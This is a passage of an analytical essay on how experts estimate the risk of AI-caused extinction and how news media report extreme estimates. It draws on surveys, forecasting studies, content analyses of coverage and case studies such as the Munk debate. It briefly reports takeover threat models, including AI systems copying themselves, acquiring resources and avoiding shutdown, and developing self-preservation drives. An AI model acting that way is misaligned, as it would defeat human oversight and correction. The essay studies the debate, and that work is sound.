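Timing explains more of the disagreement. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human wellbeing. The worried group's median was 40 percent and the sceptics' was 30 percent. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether AI will go badly wrong this century, rather than whether it ever will. The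 wider definition probably accounts for some of the convergence too, since very low wellbeing is easier to imagine than extinction.

The tournament's follow-up survey gave similar results. Hadshar reports that when participants assumed AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3 and 7 percent. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' for 2100 without the assumption, and just over twice theirs for 2200 with it.

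The same person can also give quite different estimates for different futures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports results from a newer panel that answered in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid.

Rosenberg and colleagues found two habits of thought behind these differences. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group reasoned from what happened to other species, such as large mammals on most continents, when a more intelligent one arrived. New evidence before 2030 seems unlikely to settle the disagreement. One of the best tests the participants devised was whether independent evaluators would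 find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

### Clusters of belief

Field's survey is the study people are most likely to cite as evidence of two camps. In 2025 he reported two worldviews among AI experts, one treating AI as a "controllable tool" and the other as an "uncontrollable agent". Field didn't ask his respondents for a probability, so the survey doesn't show whether these worldviews correspond to low and high p(doom).

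Field emailed about 1,090 people and got 111 responses (about 10 percent). Most invitees had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also invited around 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn connections and some AI safety researchers from a fellowship he belonged to. This is a convenience sample, so its percentages may not hold for AI researchers as a whole. Respondents rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Field looked at which answers tended to occur together.

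People who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree with the other "tool" beliefs, that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. The "agent" beliefs are that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

These statements cluster, but it doesn't follow that people do too. Height and shoe size are strongly correlated, yet most people are in between on both. In the same way, beliefs about AI can go together even when most experts hold them moderately.

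Field's own figures suggest that many respondents hold views between the two extremes. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, 43 percent agreed, and the mean on the five-point scale was 3.13, with a standard deviation of 1.19. An even split between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" would give a standard deviation of 2. The lower figure means that at most about 36 percent of respondents chose one of those two answers. These numbers don't rule out two milder groups at "agree" and "disagree".

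The clusters also overlap. Since 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements, one from each worldview. The two beliefs are compatible, because a person can think the danger is exaggerated and still want somebody to work on it.

Field found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. For example, 41 percent of people who knew little about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 15 percent of those who knew the concept well. He suggests scepticism may come more from not having read the research than from disagreeing with it.

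Differences in familiarity with AI safety ideas may partly explain the disagreement, but the relationship is weak. People more familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to think the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Squaring this gives about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for around 5 percent of the variation in answers. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The roughly ten safety researchers in the sample were both very familiar with the ideas and very worried, which probably strengthens the correlation.

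The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study are evidence against a simple version of Field's explanation. They read the main arguments, spent a median of 80 hours on the project and hardly changed their views. Field's respondents changed their opinions only slightly after reading a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology.

### The most worried group

If near-certainty were common anywhere, it should be among people who have devoted their careers to preventing catastrophe. In February 2026, 59 people going to the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question didn't specify AI as the cause.

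The median answer was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Half of the answers were between 14 and 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95. The most common answers were between 20 and 29 percent, with a second, smaller cluster at 50 percent and above. Nine people, or 15 percent, answered 70 or more. Of these studies, this one comes closest to a bimodal distribution, but the people in both clusters are worried. No estimate was near zero or as high as Yampolskiy's.

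These respondents' estimates show how worried concerned people are, but they are a poor guide to the field as a whole because people who consider the risk negligible rarely go to such meetings. Some of the estimates also depended heavily on disempowerment. One respondent put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power, which might not make the future bad.

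### Where the camps are in relation to 99 and 0

The medians of the two worried groups, 20 and 25 percent, are much closer in percentage points to LeCun's zero than to Yampolskiy's 99. The distances are less uneven in log-odds, a scale that reflects how much evidence it would take to move from one estimate to another. The table again uses 0.01 percent for LeCun's "effectively zero".

| Group | Median | Distance from 0.01% in log-odds | Distance from 99% in log-odds |
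|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, end of the 2023 study | 0.12% | 2.5 | 11.3 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| AI experts, 2022 | 3% | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| Worried group, end of the 2023 study | 20% | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | 25% | 8.1 | 5.7 |

On this scale the worried groups are somewhat closer to Yampolskiy than to LeCun, but still a long way from him. The worried group's median in the 2023 study is 5.3 from the sceptical group's median and 6.0 from Yampolskiy's estimate. A journalist who uses him to represent worried experts has therefore chosen someone further from the typical member of that group than the typical sceptic is.

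LeCun's number is a much better match for the sceptics. An editor who wants two sides could fairly quote someone at about 0.1 percent alongside someone at 20 or 25 percent, provided the story also mentions that the typical AI expert in the tournament was in between. But not everyone who gives a near-zero figure shares LeCun's lack of concern. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one sceptic wrote during the 2023 study. Another thought that a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance.

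## Counts of news coverage: what has been measured and what has not

Testing whether journalists favour people like Yampolskiy and LeCun requires counts of news coverage. In content analyses of AI news, several teams have measured how often extinction comes up, how positive the coverage is and whom reporters quote. None of these teams recorded the probabilities printed in the stories, and no other study that does so has turned up. It seems, therefore, that nobody has directly tested whether the press prints extreme estimates too often. Researchers have measured a similar problem in climate news, and their methods could be adapted.

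### How often extinction comes up

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the broadest count, covering 42,853 English-language articles about AI published on national news sites in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to list the harms in each article and sort them into categories. It listed at least one harm in 16,312 articles. Of these, 50.6 percent mentioned a harm to society, such as job losses or election misinformation. Only 7.24 percent mentioned an existential risk, which ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of environmental damage at 1.86 percent. Articles that mentioned an existential risk made up about 2.8 percent of all the AI articles.

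The ranking is less reliable than it looks. The team began with twelve categories and dropped six because GPT-4o was bad at recognising them. In some of the remaining six, only about two-thirds of its labels matched the human coders'. The team also retrieved only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mainly because of paywalls and missing pages, so newspapers that charge for access are probably underrepresented.

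The 7.24 percent is not directly comparable with the University College London survey, in which 3.4 percent of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. The articles mentioned about three harms each on average, while the researchers were asked for only one worry, so the two figures don't show that the press gives the subject twice the attention it deserves.

This study bears on the claim about frequency mainly by showing that most AI stories don't mention extinction at all, and so can't contain an extreme estimate of its risk. It doesn't show which estimates appear in the rest, because a story built around Yampolskiy's 99 percent and one reporting the survey median of 5 percent would both count as "existential risk".

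*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a second study by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, analysed 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It used a new list of risks, which had no existential category and put extinction under "AI system safety, failures, & limitations". That category appeared in 20.0 percent of the American articles, a figure that looks very different from the first study's. The category also includes everyday faults, such as chatbot safeguards that users can easily get around. Left-leaning American outlets tended to write about such faults, and right-leaning ones about extinction and loss of control.

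The first study also found that existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent of those from left-leaning ones. These differences concern topics, so they don't directly support any version of the claim about extremes. But anyone counting estimates needs outlets from across the political spectrum, because a sample of liberal newspapers could give a misleading frequency.

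In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied 208 articles mainly about AI that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The most common complaint, found in 53 percent of the articles, was that AI had technical shortcomings. Benefits were more prominent than costs in 46 percent, and costs were more prominent in 37 percent. The team describes the tone as cautious, with more about disappointed expectations than grand promises.

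This count gives a baseline for the frequency claim, because so few articles can't have contained many extreme estimates. But it is weak evidence about 2023 to 2025, when the same newspapers published far more about AI.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) analyzes 5,846 articles from 18 news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. After the launch, warnings made up a much larger share of the language about AI, and journalists referred more often to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" without explaining what the danger was. This is relevant to the claim about omission because someone who reads that experts are worried about "AI risks" can't tell whether they mean extinction or misinformation, or how many of them are worried.

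### Whom reporters quote

Other researchers have counted who interprets AI in news articles, which is closer to the claim about prominence. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) studied 1,588 articles from eight newspapers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Human coders recorded who offered each interpretation of AI in an article. Journalists offered 62.6 percent of the interpretations, business people 13.4 percent and scientists 11.5 percent.

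In an automated analysis of the same articles, politicians ranked first, at 32.8 percent, and journalists only fourth, at 14.6 percent. The software counted people and organisations that were the grammatical subject of a sentence, whether or not they were giving an opinion, and it missed most journalists because they rarely name themselves. A count of estimates would have the same problem. Software that looks for named speakers would miss a reporter's statement that experts are bitterly divided over extinction, though that statement may influence readers as much as any quotation.

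The articles in this study end in November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined the New York Times's AI coverage from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67 percent worked in the commercial technology industry. Civil society groups supplied 3.5 percent of the people mentioned. Barakat also noted that the Times called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert" but called people in the industry "AI experts". Barakat doesn't give the number of articles, so it is hard to know how precise the percentages are.

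Barakat's figures show that one industry gets a lot of space in the coverage, but a person's employer is a poor guide to their p(doom). AI Impacts found the same median, 5 percent, among researchers in industry and in academia. LeCun, who was then at Meta, and Amodei would both count towards the 67 percent, although LeCun's estimate is near zero and Amodei's is in the middle. Yampolskiy, a university professor, would be in the remaining third.

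Vicsek and colleagues found a stronger link between sources and tone. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product discussed, 71 percent were mainly positive, compared with 12 percent of those that quoted no such people. This finding also concerns prominence, but of optimism about products rather than views on extinction.

Most older research agrees that industry leads the coverage. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies that found largely positive coverage with a focus on economics. It also mentions Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who describes an "AI panic" in which journalists give claims about extinction more prominence than present-day harms. Both accounts could be right, because if only about one AI article in 36 mentions existential risk, those articles could be extremely alarming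 without much affecting the average tone.

Horvathova's master's thesis, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, focuses on British stories about AI as an existential threat and examines whose voices they include and leave out. These are the right stories for testing the prominence claim. But the thesis uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language supports particular interests, which can't establish how often the press quotes people at either extreme.

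### How researchers measured the problem in climate news

The best-known count of false balance is by Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*. They found 3,543 news articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers had published between 1988 and 2002, and they selected every sixth one, for a sample of 636. Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. The coders put each of the 340 into one of four groups:

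| How the article treated the human contribution | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only the case that humans contribute | 20 | 5.88% |
| Gave both sides but emphasised that humans contribute | 120 | 35.29% |
| Gave both sides roughly equal attention | 179 | 52.65% |
| Emphasised doubts that humans contribute | 21 | 6.18% |

They compared these results with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which represented mainstream science, and concluded that balance had become a form of bias. The 179 balanced articles were 28 percent of the full sample, since many of the others didn't discuss the cause of warming. The percentage they reported is therefore easy to misquote as half of all climate coverage.

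Boykoff and Boykoff also found that 78.20 percent of 367 relevant articles gave balanced attention to cautious and urgent approaches to action. The blog post *boykoff revisited* (2008) criticises Boykoff and Boykoff for mixing up what the science says with what people ought to do about it. That criticism seems right, because even when scientists agree on the cause of warming, the choice of policy still depends on costs and values. Coders of AI coverage would similarly need to record a person's p(doom) separately from their views on regulation.

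The balance in climate coverage didn't last. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) extended the analysis to 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers across five countries. In Earth.com's *Reporting on climate change has become more accurate*, McAllister says that nine out of ten stories accurately reported the science on human contributions to climate change. A count of AI stories from 2023 might therefore describe coverage in 2026 poorly.

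Researchers can also count people instead of arguments. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, compared 386 prominent climate contrarians with 386 highly cited climate scientists by searching about 100,000 media articles for both groups. They then repeated the comparison with two restrictions, applied separately and together. One limited the articles to 30 mainstream outlets, and the other limited the people to the 224 contrarians who had published research and the 224 most cited scientists.

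| People compared | Outlets | Articles with contrarians | Articles with scientists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 in each group | All | 26,072 | 17,530 | Contrarians in 49% more |
| 386 in each group | 30 mainstream | 2,482 | 2,463 | Contrarians in 0.8% more |
| 224 in each group | All | 16,670 | 15,896 | Contrarians in 4.9% more |
| 224 in each group | 30 mainstream | 1,619 | 2,235 | Scientists in 38% more |

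(The paper gives the third difference as 1 percent, but its own article counts make it 4.9.)

The headline result, 49 percent, comes largely from blogs and minor sites and from contrarians who aren't scientists. It also depends on how Petersen and colleagues chose the two groups. They took the contrarians from lists of conference speakers, report authors and people profiled by a website that tracks climate disinformation, so many were public advocates. They chose the scientists because their work was highly cited, and a highly cited scientist may never speak to a reporter.

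Even equal visibility would be disproportionate, because the two groups are the same size only because the study was designed that way. Petersen and colleagues cite research in which 2 to 3 percent of climate researchers were unconvinced that humans are warming the planet.

There is also evidence that false balance is less common than the climate studies suggest. Merkley's 2019 dissertation, *When experts talk, does anyone listen?*, analysed more than 280,000 news stories on ten issues where experts largely agree. Coverage usually favoured the experts' position and only occasionally cited a dissenting expert. Journalists more often erred by omission. They very rarely mentioned that experts agreed, and when they did, it was typically in the middle of an argument between politicians.

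Experts don't agree about the risk of extinction from AI, so Merkley's results may not apply to it. The results are still a reason to check for missing expert opinion as carefully as for extreme quotations. If reporters rarely mention expert opinion even when they could sum it up as "nearly all scientists agree", they may be even less likely to explain a skewed distribution with a median of 5 percent.

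### How to count the estimates

A count of estimates of AI extinction risk would begin with a sample of news stories that mention AI and words such as "extinction" or "existential risk". The search terms shouldn't include "p(doom)", "99 percent" or Yampolskiy's name, because these would skew the sample towards stories that contain an estimate, often an extreme one. Researchers should choose the outlets in advance and include some with paywalls.

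Two people would then code each story independently. For every estimate, they would record the speaker, the exact wording, the outcome it refers to, the time horizon, any conditions, and where the estimate appears in the story. If a person repeats an estimate within a story, they would count it once. A survey median needs a separate column because it summarises the views of hundreds of people.

For estimates given in words, "we are all going to die" would count as near-certain and "that will never happen" as near-zero. Comparisons with nuclear weapons fit neither category because they describe how bad AI could be, not how likely disaster is. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that such comparisons were a common theme in three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, so a rule that counted them as estimates could produce many false ones.

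The main result would be an overrepresentation ratio:

Overrepresentation ratio = share of near-certain estimates in coverage ÷ share of near-certain estimates among surveyed researchers

A ratio of 1 means the press prints near-certain estimates as often as researchers give them, and a ratio of 3 means it prints them three times as often. The same calculation works for the other bands.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose coders find 300 estimates in 200 stories, and a survey of researchers gives the shares in the fifth column.

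| Band | Given as a number | Given in words | Share of coverage | Share of researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain | 30 | 20 | 16.7% | 4% | 4.2 |
| High | 16 | 0 | 5.3% | 6% | 0.9 |
| Middle | 144 | 0 | 48.0% | 70% | 0.7 |
| Near-zero | 10 | 80 | 30.0% | 20% | 1.5 |

In this imaginary press, both extremes are overrepresented, near-certain estimates much more than near-zero ones. Middle estimates are still the most common, but they are underrepresented.

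If the coders leave out the 80 verbal dismissals, perhaps because they regard "that will never happen" as an opinion and not an estimate, only 220 estimates remain. The near-certain share rises to 22.7 percent and its ratio to 5.7. The near-zero share falls to 4.5 percent and its ratio to 0.2, so sceptics now seem to get less than a quarter of the attention they deserve. The same stories that led to the conclusion that the press overplays both extremes now lead to the conclusion that it overplays doom and ignores the sceptics.

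Software that searches for percentages would miss most people who think the risk is negligible, because they have little reason to put a number on it. It would also miss the 20 verbal predictions of doom. That would leave 200 estimates, with ratios of 3.8 for near-certain figures and 0.25 for near-zero ones.

To test the claim about prominence, the coders could give an estimate three points for appearing in the headline, two for the opening paragraphs and one for anywhere later. If the near-certain estimates average 2 points and the others average 1.2, the near-certain ones receive 100 of the 400 points, or 25 percent, and their ratio rises from 4.2 to 6.3. The point values are arbitrary, so it would be best to publish the unweighted result too.

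The ratio also depends heavily on the survey, because the share of researchers who give near-certain estimates is so small. If that share were 2 percent instead of 4, the ratio in the example would double to 8.3. In AI Impacts' real survey, the share is at most about 5 percent, so dividing by 5 would give a cautious minimum for the ratio.

A few frequently quoted people could also distort the count. If 30 of the 50 near-certain estimates came from one man's book tour, they would show that he was widely quoted but not that reporters generally seek out people who give such estimates. The coders should publish how many different people gave the estimates in each band and check whether the result holds when the most quoted person is excluded.

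The ratio can't show whether stories pair the two extremes, because the near-certain and near-zero estimates might be in different stories. Boykoff and Boykoff's approach is better for measuring this, since they classified whole articles. Coders could count the stories that give roughly equal room to someone with a near-certain estimate and someone with a near-zero one, and that include nobody in between. They could also check those stories for weight-of-evidence statements.

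## Stories from 2023 to 2025 built on the two extremes

Without a count of printed estimates, the best evidence of how journalists treat the extremes is the stories themselves. Critics of the coverage can cite an essay in TIME, a public debate in Toronto, a run of headlines about Yampolskiy, and the publicity for a book whose title predicts that everyone will die. These examples show that journalists build stories on near-certain and near-zero views, but not how often.

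Even these stories don't fit the complaint neatly. None of them pairs someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain with someone who puts the risk near zero and leaves out everyone in between, and some of the most alarming include no probability.

### A near-certain forecast without a number

On 29 March 2023 TIME published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had spent about twenty years warning about superhuman AI. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky refused to sign it because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, enforced by airstrikes on rogue data centres if necessary.

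In a 2023 essay in Time, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI in anything like present conditions, the most likely result is "that literally everyone on Earth will die". He added that he didn't mean a remote chance. The essay contains no percentage, but the wording plainly counts as near-certain.

Readers soon put a number on Yudkowsky's view. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay appeared under the title *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter took him to believe that p(doom) was above 99 percent if nothing changed, and others also wrote of 99 percent. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky himself gave a figure on another occasion, when he told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI.

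The forecast in the essay is conditional, which a single percentage can hide. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but thinks there is an even chance that a treaty will stop anyone from ever building it. That person's overall p(doom) is a middling 49.5 percent (0.5 × 0.99). Yudkowsky, by contrast, wrote in a note two days after the essay appeared that he didn't expect governments to adopt his plan. He also wrote, "I expect that we all die." The magazine didn't include this unconditional forecast, which is the one that can be compared with AI Impacts' general question.

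The essay included no opposing view, which is normal for an opinion piece, but it did describe what other experts think. Yudkowsky wrote that "many researchers steeped in these issues" shared his expectation, and that many people working on AI systems believed they were heading for catastrophe but seldom said so in public. "Many" could mean 50 people or half the field. AI Impacts' 2022 survey, already available by then, had found a median estimate of 5 percent. Near-certainty seems to be unusual even among people who study the danger full-time, so a reader of the essay would probably have badly misjudged how common his view was.

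Other writers then repeated the forecast. BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023) opened with a long quotation from the essay. The columnist assured readers that Yudkowsky was "not some random Cassandra", a description that gives them a reason to listen to him without showing whether his colleagues agree.

One forum commenter sent the essay to four friends who had no connection with AI. The first found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but deferred to the experts who believed it was possible, and so favoured slowing down. The second wanted safeguards but thought the essay overwrought. Four friends of one person are too few to represent readers in general, but the first friend's reply illustrates how easily a reader can mistake one man's opinion for that of experts in general.

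### LeCun's replies to the extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The statement gave no probability, so people with very different estimates could sign it. Someone who put the risk at 1 percent might well think it deserved as much attention as pandemics. Hinton and Amodei, who both signed, give mid-range estimates. A Washington Post headline described the risk as "on par with nukes", which a hurried reader could take as a comparison of likelihoods, although the signatories had compared only priorities.

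LeCun was much blunter two weeks later, when he told a press event in Paris that the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity was "preposterously ridiculous". In the Fortune story *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, Taylor (2023) contrasted this remark with a poll of 119 chief executives at a Yale summit, 42 percent of whom said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years. The full headline also contrasts the frightened executives with one dismissive "A.I. godfather".

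The 42 percent is the share of executives, about 50 people, who thought AI could destroy humanity within ten years. It is easy to mistake for a p(doom), but an executive who put the chance at 2 percent could have agreed. The results also make opinion look more divided than it may have been. Of the executives, 34 percent said it could happen in ten years, 8 percent said five, and 58 percent said it could never happen and they weren't worried. These shares add up to 100, so the reported results include nobody who thought AI might destroy humanity in thirty years, or who thought this was unlikely but worth worrying about. If the poll offered only those three answers, the results would have shown two camps whatever the executives believed.

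Taylor also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on a worst case of "lights-out for all of us", and Musk on the chance that AI will "go Terminator". Neither remark included an estimate of how likely the outcome is. The story opened by describing business leaders, technologists and AI experts as divided over whether AI will bring a renaissance or humanity's downfall. The only survey results it cited came from people who run companies such as Walmart and Coca-Cola, not from researchers.

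Taylor's story gave LeCun's reasons as well as his insult. LeCun accepted that machines would eventually outsmart people, but thought this was many years away. He compared worrying about their safety now to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. He also said that people wouldn't build a system if it turned out to be unsafe. His confidence therefore depends on a prediction about how engineers and companies will behave, which a reader might doubt even after accepting everything he said about the technology.

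In October 2024, LeCun told the Wall Street Journal that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S." He argued that current AI was less intelligent than a cat.

### Two against two in Toronto

A formal debate is more likely than most formats to produce a clash of extremes. On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held one on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, argued for the motion. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

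Only one side was at an extreme. In a table of the speakers' positions, Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, recorded Tegmark's estimate as above 10 percent. LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, and Mitchell refused to give a number but considered it negligible. In an interview with The Hub (2023) before the debate, Tegmark said he didn't want to seem like "some sort of gloomer who thinks all is lost". The debate therefore set a middle estimate against two near-zero ones. (Tegmark later became much more pessimistic, and by 2025 his figure was above 90 percent, so a content analysis would have to record when people gave their estimates.)

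Bengio's entry in the table shows how a false estimate can get into circulation. Von Wendt at first gave Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10 to 50 percent. Bengio corrected this in a comment. The range was for the arrival of superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands he had asked for at a workshop of researchers, not from his own estimate. Most people whose estimates are misreported probably never see the mistake.

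The motion set no minimum probability for a threat, so a person at the survey median could have voted either way. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, told Mitchell that the organisers had deliberately chosen "existential" as a high bar. He defined it by severity alone, as the end of human civilisation or damage so great that civilisation never returns to its earlier course. A researcher who put the probability at 5 percent might vote yes because a 1 in 20 chance of such an outcome is a serious threat, or no because it probably won't happen.

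Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion, 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they were willing to change their minds. The electronic voting broke down at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. The first result to circulate was 61 to 39, which the organisers later corrected to 64 to 36. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists this as a win for LeCun and Mitchell by a swing of three points.

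Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied to the email, and a three-point change could easily be chance. A Munk Debates (2023) summary of The Hub's report on the vote also wrongly stated that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, when three points was the net change. If one in ten people on each side had switched, the majority would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, leaving 63.6 percent in favour, which rounds to the published 64. A minority view can therefore gain ground in a debate even when both sides are equally persuasive, because the majority has more people to lose.

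In much of the argument, the speakers were addressing different questions. The LessWrong post *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes* lists five ways in which they talked past one another. The most important for comparing estimates is that LeCun counted on people to solve the problem and so saw no existential risk, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that someone would solve it. The post compares this to fires, which rarely spread through cities, but only because cities have fire brigades and building codes. People who agree on every fact could still reasonably disagree about whether to call such a danger small or large.

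LeCun and Mitchell also meant different things by their dismissals. LeCun thought superhuman AI was coming and would be controllable. He told Griffiths that he wasn't worried and that he had a possible design for safe AI, but that nobody had built it, "so we don't know if it works". Mitchell doubted that AI would become capable enough to be a threat in the near future, and said she couldn't possibly answer about AI in 500 years. Reporting that both put the risk at zero would leave out LeCun's reliance on an untested design and Mitchell's uncertainty about the distant future.

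Von Wendt, who strongly favours Bengio and Tegmark's side, suspected that Mitchell had made LeCun look like a moderate. He suggested that next time it might help to put someone like Yudkowsky beside Bengio, so that Bengio would seem moderate too. He was speculating, as he hadn't measured the audience's reactions. But if advocates on both sides think this way, they will want extreme speakers on the stage, as organisers do.

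### Headlines about one man's estimate

The clearest examples of an extreme figure in a headline come from 2024, and all concern Yampolskiy. Some followed his comments to Business Insider disagreeing with Musk, who had told a conference in March that AI had perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of ending humanity. Others followed Yampolskiy's appearance on the Lex Fridman Podcast a few months later.

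After the first event, TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)* contrasted the expert's estimate with that of Elon Musk, who supposedly thought the chance was "only" 10 to 20 percent. Taken literally, the headline gives the probability of a probability, because p(doom) already means the probability of doom. TechRadar reported in its headline that a top researcher expected AI to end humanity, "but don't worry, Elon Musk disagrees".

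Musk's estimate is two to four times the median in AI Impacts' survey. He could be the more worried voice in a story about typical researchers, but beside Yampolskiy he seems reassuring. Yampolskiy's extreme figure represents an unusual opinion, and it also makes a fairly high estimate look low. TechRadar contrasts Yampolskiy with Musk and only mentions LeCun in the text, although the usual complaint about such coverage would suggest LeCun as the opponent.

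The podcast led to another round of stories. On 5 June 2024 Business Insider put a 99.9 percent chance that AI "wipes us out" in its headline. Windows Central's *Will AI end humanity?* used the same figure and paired Yampolskiy with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has put the risk at 70 percent or more. Both are pessimists, Yampolskiy in the near-certain band and Kokotajlo in the high band, and the headline calls their estimates "alarmingly high". The story overstates how worried the field is, but it doesn't suggest that the field is split.

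Business Insider's story is the only one of these examples known to include a survey median. Altchek wrote that a study of 2,700 AI researchers had "indicated there's only a 5% chance" of extinction. The number is right, but the wording makes it sound as if the researchers had measured the risk. A reader could easily conclude that Yampolskiy disagrees with a scientific finding, when he disagrees with the median of researchers' answers, which ranged from 0 to more than 70 percent.

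In a content analysis, these four headlines from 2024 would count as near-certain, three for their figures and TechRadar's for its wording, but all four have Yampolskiy as their source. The outlets thought his view was worth a headline, but their stories don't show that they looked for other people who shared it.

### The book, the radio report and the review

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As in the essay, the forecast is conditional and stated in words rather than as a number. They argue that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence, a system smarter than humanity as a whole, with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They also expect someone to build one eventually unless governments prevent it.

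National Public Radio (NPR) covered the authors' campaign in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (Kaste, 2025). Soares compared AI development to a car heading for a cliff and said the end might be a couple of years away or a dozen, but he gave no percentage. The only p(doom) in the story, around 50 percent, came from Jonathan Liu, whose start-up had built an AI agent to swipe through a dating app for its users. Liu said he was smiling because nobody could do anything about it.

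Kaste presented the opposing case briefly and mostly without naming the critics. He said that some doubted current training methods could produce human-level intelligence, and that others thought the doomers were unwittingly promoting the industry. He also mentioned that a writer in The Atlantic had called Soares and Yudkowsky "useful idiots". None of this amounts to a near-zero estimate. Someone could think that current methods will fail but later ones will be deadly, or that Soares and Yudkowsky are helping AI companies sell their products, and still put the risk at 10 percent.

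NPR's report featured an economist who had put off risky brain surgery because he expected superhuman AI to end civilisation soon or, if he was lucky, to offer him a safer treatment. It gave no survey median. The person in it who came closest to the typical researcher's view was Natalia Trounce, a Berkeley student in an AI safety club, who thought many things were possible but that doom was "not the most likely scenario at this stage". NPR published a reading list with the report that linked to experts' scepticism about superhuman AI arriving soon, but people listening on the radio wouldn't have seen it.

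By contrast, Kraus examined the same book's argument in a review for Lawfare, a website on law and national security. He concluded that the argument depends on three unsettled questions: how hard it is to give a superintelligence safe goals, whether one with bad goals would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one.

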